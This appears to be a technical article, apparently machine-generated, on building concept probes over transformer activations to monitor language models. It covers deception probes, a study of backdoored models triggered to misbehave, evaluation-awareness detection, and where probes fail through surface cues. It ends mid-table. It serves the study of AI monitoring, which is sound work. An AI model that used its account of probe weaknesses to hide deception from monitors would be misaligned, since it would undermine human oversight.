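# Detecting concepts in transformer activations with probes, lenses and hierarchies of detectors

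## What a concept detector reads, and what its score means

A concept detector is a function that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and returns a score for one concept, such as *mammal* or *deception*. It uses these internal numbers rather than the text the model writes. Developers want this score because a model might write a reassuring sentence while its internal state contains information that the sentence omits. A typical detector's formula is short, but it is harder to know what to conclude from a high score, and the answer depends on what the numbers are.

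### From a sentence to a stack of vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in pieces called tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program that splits the text might turn *The terrier barked at the postman.* into nine tokens: *The*, *terr*, *ier*, *barked*, *at*, *the*, *post*, *man* and the full stop. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so at this stage *bank* has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

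The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which has two parts. Attention brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, which is how the two uses of *bank* come apart. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their result to what was already there. If h(ℓ) stands for a token's vector after layer ℓ, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

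h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum as a "residual stream", a channel through which all the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, so a detector at layer 20 can pick up something that layer 5 wrote. The paper also points out that the individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. So if the concept "mammal" is there, it probably lies in a combination of many coordinates rather than in a single one.

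The vectors have hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per vector, the nine tokens of the terrier sentence give 9 × 33 = 297 vectors, counting the initial ones, or about 1.2 million numbers. Each of these vectors is an activation. A detector usually reads one activation at a time, and the choice of which one matters a good deal. The model processes text from left to right, so the activation at *The* holds nothing about the terrier, and the activation at *terr* would be the same if the word were *territory*. Activations from *ier* onwards can represent the animal.

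### Concepts as directions

Detectors are simple because their builders assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) breaks the hypothesis into two claims: adding the vectors of several concepts represents their combination, and the length of a concept's vector represents how strongly the concept is present. The idea has roots in word vectors of 2013, where subtracting *queen* from *king* gave roughly the same result as subtracting *woman* from *man*.

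The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent every concept as a direction, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several counterexamples, including models that place the days of the week on a circle and others that arrange numbers along a spiral. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has a lot of evidence behind it, but it is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only when it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset. That seems right, and it means the hypothesis needs to be checked again for each detector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which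 representations they count as the same.

An older case shows that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 study of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as *mine* and *yours*, from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The activations had contained the information all along, but organised by whose stone it was rather than by colour.

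*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model represents features linearly from the claim that a linear function can read them out. A detector needs the second claim to be true. The first can hold without the second because models seem to store more concepts than their activations have coordinates, an idea known as superposition. The directions for that many concepts cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a detector for one concept will pick up a little of others. Lack of space for features is probably not the problem, since the paper's mathematics allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when a linear function has to be able to read them.

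### The linear probe

The standard detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training on labelled examples fixes the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself stays as it is.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and a probe for *dog* had w = (2, −1) and b = −1. For the activation (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. For (0.2, 1.0), the sum is −1.6 and the score is about 0.17. The activations that score exactly 0.5 form the line 2x − y = 1, which is perpendicular to w. People call w "the *dog* direction" that the probe has found.

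Moving the first activation a long way, to (2.5, 2.5), leaves the sum at 5 − 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score at 0.82, because the move is parallel to the dividing line. With 4,096 coordinates, an activation can shift in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Doubling w and b leaves the dividing line in place but raises the first score from 0.82 to 0.95. So the score can be read as a probability only after calibration, which adjusts scores so that, for example, about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 are true cases.

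Language-processing researchers were training classifiers on hidden activations by 2015, before the current language models existed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the method systematically to image models. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each layer and found that classes became easier to separate with depth. On one network, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied the direction a probe learns. A user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and keeps the vector perpendicular to the boundary, called the "concept activation vector". Moving a zebra's activation slightly along that vector shows how sensitive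 the model's *zebra* classification is to stripes. Because a random set of pictures also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues retrained each vector many times, typically 500, and kept only the concepts whose effect was consistent.

### Two things called a lens

The word "lens" has two unrelated meanings in this field. One is the vocabulary lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the model into scores over the model's output tokens. It uses the same matrix that the model uses to pick its next token, sometimes after a correction for the layer. The scores rank the tokens, perhaps with *dog* and *puppy* near the top. A vocabulary lens needs no labelled examples, but it can only identify concepts that a token can name, which excludes concepts such as *deceiving by omission*.

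The other usage comes from HatCat, an open-source project for monitoring and steering language models. Its "concept lenses" are small classifiers, each trained to recognise one concept in a model's activations. Each is a probe as defined by the previous section's formula, or a close variant, and returns a single number. The project takes its concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and SUMO, a formal catalogue of general concepts. It claims to run more than 8,000 of these classifiers with a delay of under 25 milliseconds.

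Both kinds of lens start from existing names, but a sparse autoencoder learns without labels. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and, at the same time, how to write each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers must then work out what each direction stands for, and the dictionary may not include the concept they wanted.

### Three readings of a high score

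Suppose a detector for *deception* gives 0.93 at some token of a model's answer. People take such a score to support at least three claims: that one can decode the concept from the activation, that the model uses the concept to produce its answer, or that the text mentions deception.

Decodability is the claim closest to what a probe measures, but it does not imply that the network has the concept. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained image network and found that its random layers alone reduced the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Useful information about the digits was available, though the network had no concept of a digit by any ordinary standard. A low score, or even a probe that fails altogether, also does not show that the information is absent, as the Othello case illustrates.

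To say that a model uses a concept is to make a causal claim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an activation can hold leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe will detect these as readily as information the model does use. It may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the frequency of certain words. To establish use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the direction from the activation and checking whether the output changes.

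This gap seems to matter less when a detector serves as an alarm than when it is meant to explain the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The researchers derived a direction from a few pairs of prompts, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by *yes* or by *no*. None of the prompts needed to involve the trigger. Scores along that direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input outscored a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The detector worked, but it did not show how the model came to misbehave. Sharkey and colleagues are stricter about probes in general and would use them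 only to generate hypotheses about causes, though they allow that a correlation may be enough if it holds on the data where the detector will run. That condition is important, because a correlation that the model does not depend on has no particular reason to hold when the data changes.

Mention is the reading people most easily overlook. A summary of the Trojan horse story, a refusal to help someone cheat a landlord, and an actual lie all involve deception. A probe trained to distinguish passages about deception from passages about gardening will probably give all three high scores, with perhaps the lowest for the lie, because the lie never mentions deception. The labelled examples have to separate these cases, because nothing in the formula does. For *mammal*, mention is often all the user wants to detect, but for *deception* it is the most common cause of false alarms. HatCat proposes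 comparing scores from the activations with scores from the written text and treating a large disagreement as deception. But the two can disagree without any deception, since a model that replies politely to a rude customer may well represent rudeness without expressing it.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Kim et al., 2025) found that scores along concept vectors are noisy and that the very highest activations are the most reliable evidence of a concept. If this holds generally, the difference between scores of 0.4 and 0.6 means little, and one very high score in a passage may be better evidence than a raised average across it.

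### Terrier, dog, mammal, animal

Each detector also targets a concept of a particular breadth. A terrier is a dog, a dog is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal. A taxonomy records these is-a links and numbers its levels from the most general, so here *animal* is level 0 and *terrier* is level 3. Labels carry over along the links, so any passage about a terrier is also a positive example for *dog*, *mammal* and *animal*, and a passage with no animal in it is a negative example for all four.

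Part-of links work differently. A paw is part of a dog but is not a dog, and a sentence about a rabbit's paw would make a bad positive example for *dog*. WordNet records both kinds of link, so anyone who builds detectors from it has to keep them apart. Models may also represent the two differently. Lee and colleagues' table includes is-a relations among those that researchers have found in linear form, but lists a general part–whole relation as not observed.

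Detectors at several levels of generality are useful partly because general detectors cover cases that specific ones miss. No one will train a detector for every species, but a good *mammal* detector should still fire on a pangolin. Specific detectors give the user more to act on. Someone who hears that a model's answer involves deception will want to know whether the model invented a source or concealed a mistake. Using several levels also makes some errors visible without labels, which a flat list of unrelated detectors does not. If a passage scores 0.9 for *terrier* and 0.1 for *animal*, at least one of the two detectors is wrong. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* makes a related criticism of an existing family of models that route their predictions through named concepts, because these models do not represent the relations between concepts and need training labels at each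 level of detail.

A hierarchy can also reduce computation. With thousands of concepts, one can run the detector for *dog* only when *mammal* has fired, and skip whole branches of the tree on most tokens. But if *mammal* fails to fire when it should, *dog* and *terrier* never run, however good those two detectors are.

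## Defining a concept and collecting labelled examples

A linear probe has the same formula for every concept, so what it detects depends on its labelled examples. It learns whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The concept may be only one of several differences between them, and nothing in training favours it over the others.

Suppose a developer wants a detector for flattery. She asks a language model to write 500 replies that flatter a user who has shared a poem, and she takes 500 sentences from an encyclopedia as negatives. After training on most of these, the probe gets 99% of the rest right. It may have learned flattery, but it would do just as well if it had learned a topic (poems), a style (chatty remarks addressed to *you*) or a keyword (*brilliant*). The leftover examples cannot reveal which, because they come from the same two piles. New sentences can:

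| New sentence | Flattery? | Topic detector | Style detector | Keyword detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poem's second stanza does not scan. | no | fires | silent | silent |
| Thanks for getting in touch! You'll find us open from nine. | no | silent | fires | silent |
| The brilliant flash of the supernova faded within weeks. | no | silent | silent | fires |
| It would be superfluous to audit the accounts of so careful a chairman. | yes | silent | silent | silent |

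### From a word to a definition

The developer also needs to decide what counts as flattery. A dictionary might define it as "praise that the speaker thinks undeserved and gives in order to please". A labeller who reads *Your poem is brilliant* cannot apply this definition, because the sentence doesn't show what the speaker thinks. The developer can give labellers more context, or settle for a definition based on what is visible in the text, such as praise much stronger than the work supports. Deception presents the same difficulty because it also depends on what the speaker believes.

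In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto worked through the whole process for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They treat a concept as a set of features that determine what belongs to it, and found those features by trying to label examples. A language model that had not seen the draft definition wrote passages with and without the concept. The researchers labelled the passages independently, noted any features they had relied on that were missing from the draft, and revised the definition. Two or three rounds were enough. Ambition became the desire to reach a goal, a result or higher status through effort, skill or courage, so a man who merely hopes to win the lottery does not count.

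### Writing, relabelling and cleaning the examples

The Toronto researchers started from text unrelated to their concepts so that sentence structure would not reveal the label. They took passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, and filtered out fragments and passages that were not about people, which left 30,000 templates. For each template they used, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one positive and one negative example with the same structure and a new meaning. One template is "I want the girls to understand this," said Miss Anstice with decision. The positive example for ambition is "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently. The negative example is "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty. The prompts also changed the setting every five examples, using settings such as the workplace, sports and social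 media.

The prompt for negative examples excluded the opposite of the concept as well as the concept itself. The ambition data should therefore contain few people who conspicuously lack ambition, so it is unclear how the detector will score *She had no ambition at all*.

GPT-4o did not always write what the prompt asked for, and there were tens of thousands of examples, too many to check by hand, so the researchers also used it to label them. They put the concept's definition in the labelling prompt and refined the prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched human ones more than 90% of the time on at least 360 examples per concept. Four people labelled the examples for ambition and envy, with substantial agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers dropped the examples that had caused too much disagreement or hesitation. GPT-4o's labels matched the human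 ones on 98% of the remaining 360 examples for ambition and 93% of the remaining 471 for envy. For investigation and democracy, which one person labelled alone, the match was 92%. The figures for ambition and envy apply to fairly clear cases, so GPT-4o's labels for borderline examples in the training data are probably less accurate. Finally, the researchers kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o had given the two halves opposite labels.

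*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) removes borderline cases from its training data. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, along with its confidence, and the researchers discarded every example with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. This gives cleaner labels, but the detector is not trained on middling cases, where a user probably needs its score most. However, the researchers did test their probes on prompts written by people rather than by GPT-4o.

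Keywords are the most obvious give-away. When the high-stakes team simply asked GPT-4o for examples, the results leaned too heavily on particular words, so they had it invent a variety of situations first. Abdelwahab and colleagues deleted every pair in which either text contained a stem of the concept's name or of a close synonym, such as *ambit-* and *aspir-* for ambition, or *env-* and *jealous-* for envy. (Taken literally, *env-* also rules out *envelope*.)

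Labelled examples can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with meaning, and a probe may pick up on those differences. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) compared benchmark questions with ordinary requests to a chatbot. The median question had 248 characters and the median request 113, so a probe could have done well by measuring length. She sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of requests for each bin, which gave 1,076 examples of each kind. She also found that a language model rewriting requests as exam questions sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field. A probe for benchmark questions flagged 55–70% of these rewrites before she removed such leftovers and 94–95% afterwards, so the leftovers had hidden how often the probe mistook rewritten requests for benchmark questions.

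The last step is to split the data. The Toronto researchers used 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. Texts that derive from one source should stay on the same side of a split. If five paraphrases of one flattering reply end up on both sides, the probe can pass the test by recognising the reply. Splitting a pair of texts with opposite labels tends to make the test score too low, because a probe that has memorised the structure of the positive example will tend to misjudge its negative partner.

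### What the Toronto probes learned

Abdelwahab and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of seven open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, when the probe reads the activation at the last token of each example.

| Concept | Examples | Accuracy, layer 15 | Accuracy, layer 32 | With 80 parameters, layers 15 and 32 |
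|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 91% | 92% | 80%, 88% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 90% | 92% | 79%, 87% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 96% | 95% | 80%, 92% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 95% | 94% | 87%, 87% |

The full probes have 4,096 weights, which might be enough to learn the concept from the training data even if the model had not represented it. To test this, the researchers compressed each activation to its main directions of variation and trained smaller probes. Accuracy fell, but probes with 80 parameters still scored far above chance. Accuracy dropped to about 50% when the researchers trained probes on shuffled labels or on activations from randomised text.

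A linear probe on the average of the input vectors of all the tokens in an example, which used none of the model's layers, detected ambition with 87% accuracy. An input vector depends only on its token, and an average discards word order, so this probe amounts to a weighted word count. Vocabulary alone therefore separates the ambitious passages from the others almost as well as the last-token activations at layer 15 do, even after the filter on word stems. The difference in vocabulary is easy to see in some pairs for *investigation*. In one, the positive example has a solution discovered "amid hypotheses and failed trials", while in the negative example someone sends out a proposal "amidst cheers and congratulations".

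This means that 91% should be compared with 87% rather than 50%, though it doesn't prove that the probe at layer 15 relies on vocabulary. The shuffling test can't detect the problem, because it breaks the link between words and labels along with every other link. A word-count baseline takes almost no compute, and anyone who builds a concept dataset should probably run one before training probes.

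Abdelwahab and colleagues then tested the probes on longer texts. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 50 stories, each with three ten-sentence paragraphs that lacked the concept, joined by two sentences that expressed it. The researchers ran the probes after every word and averaged the scores across stories. With last-token activations, the average score for ambition in Llama-3-8B rose above 0.5 in the two joining sentences and fell below it elsewhere. With a running average over the whole story so far, the pattern disappeared. The researchers take this as evidence that the models do more than count words.

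That conclusion seems too strong. A word count over the whole story would not distinguish the two sentences, but a word count over the current sentence would probably rise and fall much as the probe did, and the researchers did not compare the probe with such a count. They also chose the layer for each concept that best tracked these same stories. For Llama-3-8B, this was layer 13 for ambition, 31 for investigation, 7 for democracy and 10 for envy. The test does show that the probes keep working when the concept appears partway through a longer text, which the short examples could not establish.

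The researchers acknowledge several limits. One model wrote all the examples from the same prompts, so the test accuracy may overstate how well the probes handle other text. They checked only a sample of the pairs for matching structure, and subtler patterns may still leak the label. The annotators were students rather than linguists, and some of the examples were quite subjective. The results for democracy point to a related problem. The probes matched GPT-4o's labels 95–96% of the time, but those labels matched the human annotator's only 92% of the time. Discarding pairs with equal labels probably removed some errors, but the probes may also have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing and labelling.

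### Choosing the negatives

Random text is the easiest source of negative examples, but it makes poor training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in the usual way, using a collection of harmful prompts and an unrelated collection of ordinary ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but caught only 0% to 43% of harmful prompts from two other collections. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

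To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its structure, so that *How to make a bomb* became *How to make a bread*. The probes still classed 63–92% of the harmless versions as harmful. Rewording the harmless versions to remove the originals' phrasing brought accuracy back to 83–100%. The probes also had a false alarm rate of 40–80% on harmless questions with alarming words, such as *How to kill a Python process*. The models themselves, when asked whether a prompt was harmful, were right at least 96% of the time.

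Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, since probes on other layers and other types of classifier failed in the same way. Their experiments do not establish this, because every probe used unrelated text as negative examples and none was trained on the bread question labelled *harmless*.

That question is an example of a matched negative, a text that resembles a positive in everything but the concept. For flattery, the developer could pair *Your poem is brilliant, and I wouldn't change a word* with *Your poem is short, and I wouldn't print it yet*. Matching removes only the differences that someone has thought of. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction for whether a model is facing a test or a real user. The two prompts in a pair match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording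 that indicates one situation or the other, so the paper argues that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. But a probe that had only learned to detect words like *benchmark* would also separate the pairs.

A stronger method is to vary the suspected give-away independently of the concept, so that it does not predict the label. Devbunova tested this on the same distinction, between tests and real use. She first trained a standard probe to distinguish benchmark questions, which have a rigid layout, from free-form requests to a chatbot. When she had the requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe had learned layout rather than style. She then trained a second probe on data in which both layouts occurred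 with both labels, and the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%.

The second probe may still not have learned to distinguish tests from real use. Its free-form "tests" all came from one collection of dialogues and its real requests all came from another source, so it could have learned to recognise the sources instead. When Devbunova gave it prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests made for testing models, it classified every prompt as real use.

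Applying the same method to keywords requires text that names the concept without expressing it and text that expresses it without naming it. *The king had grown tired of flattery* is a negative for the developer's detector, and the remark about the chairman's accounts is a positive. Negatives that name the concept are probably most important for deception, where false alarms usually come from text that only mentions it.

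A probe trained without negatives that name the concept is likely to respond to the name. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, built a library of 17 categories of concept, with positives, matched negatives and negatives on closely related subjects. They trained probes on it and then told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention a given concept. The model complied, but the probe's score, with activations averaged over all tokens, was up to 0.63 higher than when the prompt left the concept out. Scores also rose when the instruction described the concept without naming it. Whether these are false alarms depends on how the concept is defined. A probe for text that involves polar bears should respond to a prompt that forbids mentioning them, but a probe for lies should not respond to a prompt that forbids lying.

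Earlier studies of emotion in language models used texts containing words such as *devastated*. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested probes on texts without such keywords. He wrote 96 short scenes that convey an emotion through the situation alone, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and a small urn across from it. The scenes covered eight emotions with three topics each, and he added 96 neutral scenes on the same topics. In all six models, probes separated emotional from neutral scenes perfectly, so keywords cannot explain everything such probes detect. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder without keywords. AUROC was 1–7% lower than on texts with them, and the smallest models had the largest losses. The perfect score deserves some caution because it comes from only 192 scenes by a single writer, and the emotional scenes may differ from the neutral ones in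 other ways, such as how much is at stake. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) extends the approach to 480 items.

Variety in the training data also helps. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs fail after trivial changes to the text, but that adding four writing styles to the training data was enough to make them work on styles outside it. Sibling concepts in a taxonomy can supply more negative examples, such as texts about cats for a *dog* detector.

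### When a prompt serves as the definition

Many deception probes are trained without any actual lies. The developer takes a factual statement and presents it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, then trains a probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. The pair of instructions in effect defines deception. The replies are identical, which rules out vocabulary and style as cues. The developer also excludes the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on activations from *The blue whale is the* but not from the words that determine whether the statement is true.

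Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of instructions affects a probe's performance in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, sets of facts, layers and token selections. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token selection 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. The instructions ranged from white lies to forgery, while the sets of facts were all collections of short statements, so more varied training texts might have had a larger effect. Still, a developer who uses this method should spend more time on the instructions than on the facts.

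The default pair consists of instructions to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one. It gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets. The best single alternative, which the researchers chose on separate validation data, reached 0.721. They also wrote pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and the overt lie. Picking the best of these for each test set raised the mean to 0.797, but they picked after seeing the results, so this figure is an upper limit on what choosing among these pairs in advance could achieve. On synthetic data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three for its own kind in 8.

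The gains varied widely between tests. The default pair already scored 0.984 on a test where a model must convince someone of a falsehood. On a test where models lie under pressure about facts they know, it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, and the pair about giving convenient answers raised the score to 0.697. The default probe also wrongly flagged many pieces of fiction as deceptive. In one case, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the model answered truthfully about software faults. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of the truth classified it correctly.

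Natarajan and colleagues interpret their results as showing that such probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* supports a narrower reading for a related kind of probe, which responded to whether the model had been instructed to deceive and could not distinguish successful deception from failed attempts. Pairs of this kind contain no examples of a model lying without being instructed to.

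## Fitting the probe: method, layer and token position

A probe depends on its labelled texts and on the developer's choice of a formula for the weights, a layer to read, and a way to get one score from a text with many tokens.

### Four ways to compute the weights

The simplest method averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

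This is the difference of means. It needs no optimisation and works with few examples, but it ignores how activations vary within each class. Suppose there are only two coordinates. Positives average (2, 1), negatives average (0, 0), and within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, so the covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The two coordinates therefore tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept. The difference of means gives w = (2, 1), which adds the coordinates and so adds up this shared variation. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) cancels some of it by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

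w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here the result is (3.33, −1.67), which has the same direction as (2, −1). The second weight is negative even though positive examples have the higher average on that coordinate. The coordinate carries little information about the concept, but it measures the shared variation well, so the probe can use it to subtract that variation.

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the threshold lies midway between the two average scores, the accuracy of any w is

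Φ( w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / (2√(wᵀΣw)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along (2, 1), the class averages are 5 apart and the standard deviation is √8.2 ≈ 2.86, so the accuracy is Φ(0.87), or about 81%. Along (2, −1), the averages are only 3 apart, but the standard deviation falls to √1.8 ≈ 1.34 and the accuracy rises to Φ(1.12), about 87%. With equally many examples of each class, no linear probe can do better on these data. A probe that read the first coordinate and ignored the second would get 84%, so the plain difference is worse than throwing half the data away.

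The correction is harder with real activations. For 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate of it from a few hundred examples has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to the diagonal of the estimate. As λ grows, the LDA direction approaches the plain difference.

Regularised logistic regression skips the covariance matrix and looks for the w and b that minimise

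−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is the label (1 or 0) and pᵢ = sigmoid(w·hᵢ + b) is the probe's score. The first part penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights. In the example, the true probability that an activation (x, y) is positive is sigmoid(3.33x − 1.67y − 2.5), so with enough data logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA. Unlike LDA, it doesn't assume that the classes are Gaussian. The penalty matters because, when coordinates outnumber examples, some plane nearly always separates the training data perfectly. Without a penalty the weights would then grow without limit and push every training score towards 0 or 1.

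Small nonlinear networks go further:

p = sigmoid(a·ReLU(Ah + c) + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrix A along with a, b and c. Such a probe can learn boundaries that are not flat. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, no straight line separates Tuesday and Friday from the other five days, but a small network can. The price is more parameters, results that depend on the random starting weights, and no single direction to use for steering.

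*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compares the three linear methods on 17 concepts in six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on 400 examples and tested on 100 others. The mean AUROC was 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for LDA and 0.965 for the difference of means. Nearly all of the gap came from a minority of cases. Logistic regression improved on the difference of means by 0.002 in the 54 of 102 combinations of model and concept where the difference of means already reached 0.99, but by 0.119 in the 22 where it fell below 0.95. These low scores were mostly on deception, threat severity, causation and authorization.

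These data are probably too easy to show which of the better methods is best, since logistic regression separated the test examples perfectly in 67% of cases. Language models wrote all the pairs, and human raters judged only about 63% of the deception and causation pairs valid. Many of the negative examples expressed the opposite of the concept, so a "deception" probe trained on them may partly track honesty.

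The difference of means also needs more data in some models than in others. Henry split the examples for each concept in half and computed the direction from each half. In seven models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means identical. In Gemma 2 2B it was 0.76, although a trained probe could still read the concepts. He estimates that this model would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. The split-half check takes almost no compute and can reveal an unstable direction before anyone relies on it.

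### Why steering may favour the plain difference

Steering a model means adding a multiple of a vector to its activations as it generates text, to make a concept more prominent in the output. The best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily the best one for steering.

In the example, adding the difference (2, 1) to the average negative at (0, 0) produces the average positive, (2, 1). An equally long step along the LDA direction produces (2, −1). The LDA probe scores this point higher than the average positive, even though the step lowered the second coordinate, which the concept raises. Fewer than 1 in 200 positives lie as far from the average positive as this point does. Later layers have rarely processed such activations, so their output is hard to predict.

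This geometric argument about two well-behaved clouds of points doesn't show that the plain difference steers better in a real model. Henry mentions a small pilot on sentiment in one Qwen model, where a single fixed direction had almost no effect in the deep layers and using a separate direction for each layer had the strongest effect. He treats the question as open.

### From many tokens to one score

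A probe gives a score sⱼ for each token j, and the developer usually wants one score for the whole text. There are several common ways to get it:

- last token: sₙ
- mean: (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- maximum: the largest sⱼ
- attention-weighted: Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

In the attention-weighted version, training fits a vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and a vector v, which determines what the token contributes to the score.

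For a text of a sentence or two, the choice of token position often makes little difference. The activation at the last token can draw on everything before it, but the model may not have carried the concept that far, particularly in a long text. The best position also depends on the concept. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness at the last token of an instruction and refusal at the last token after the instruction.

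Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal from short passages. If ten tokens score 5 and ten others score −1, the mean is 2. If the same ten tokens are in a 1,000-token text where every other token scores −1, the mean is −0.94. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that a running average over their stories similarly hid the two sentences that contained the concept.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution and fits Goldberg and colleagues' finding that the highest activations are the most reliable. However, each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose one ordinary token in 10,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless 100-token prompt would set off the detector about 1% of the time, while a harmless 900,000-token prompt would contain about 90 such tokens and almost always set it off.

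Attention weighting works well on texts of moderate length, because a probe can learn to give relevant tokens large weights. In a much longer text, the ordinary tokens can still outweigh them by sheer number. If each of ten relevant tokens has 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they make up about half the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but about 0.1% in a text of 900,000.

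### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these effects. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests included prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which the researchers made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories.

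Two of their designs are meant to keep the benefit of a maximum without its false alarms. Both first transform each token's activation with a small network. MultiMax then scores the tokens with several vectors, takes the highest score for each vector, and adds these scores up. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. The researchers also tested an older design that takes the maximum of a moving average in which each new token counts for half.

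| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
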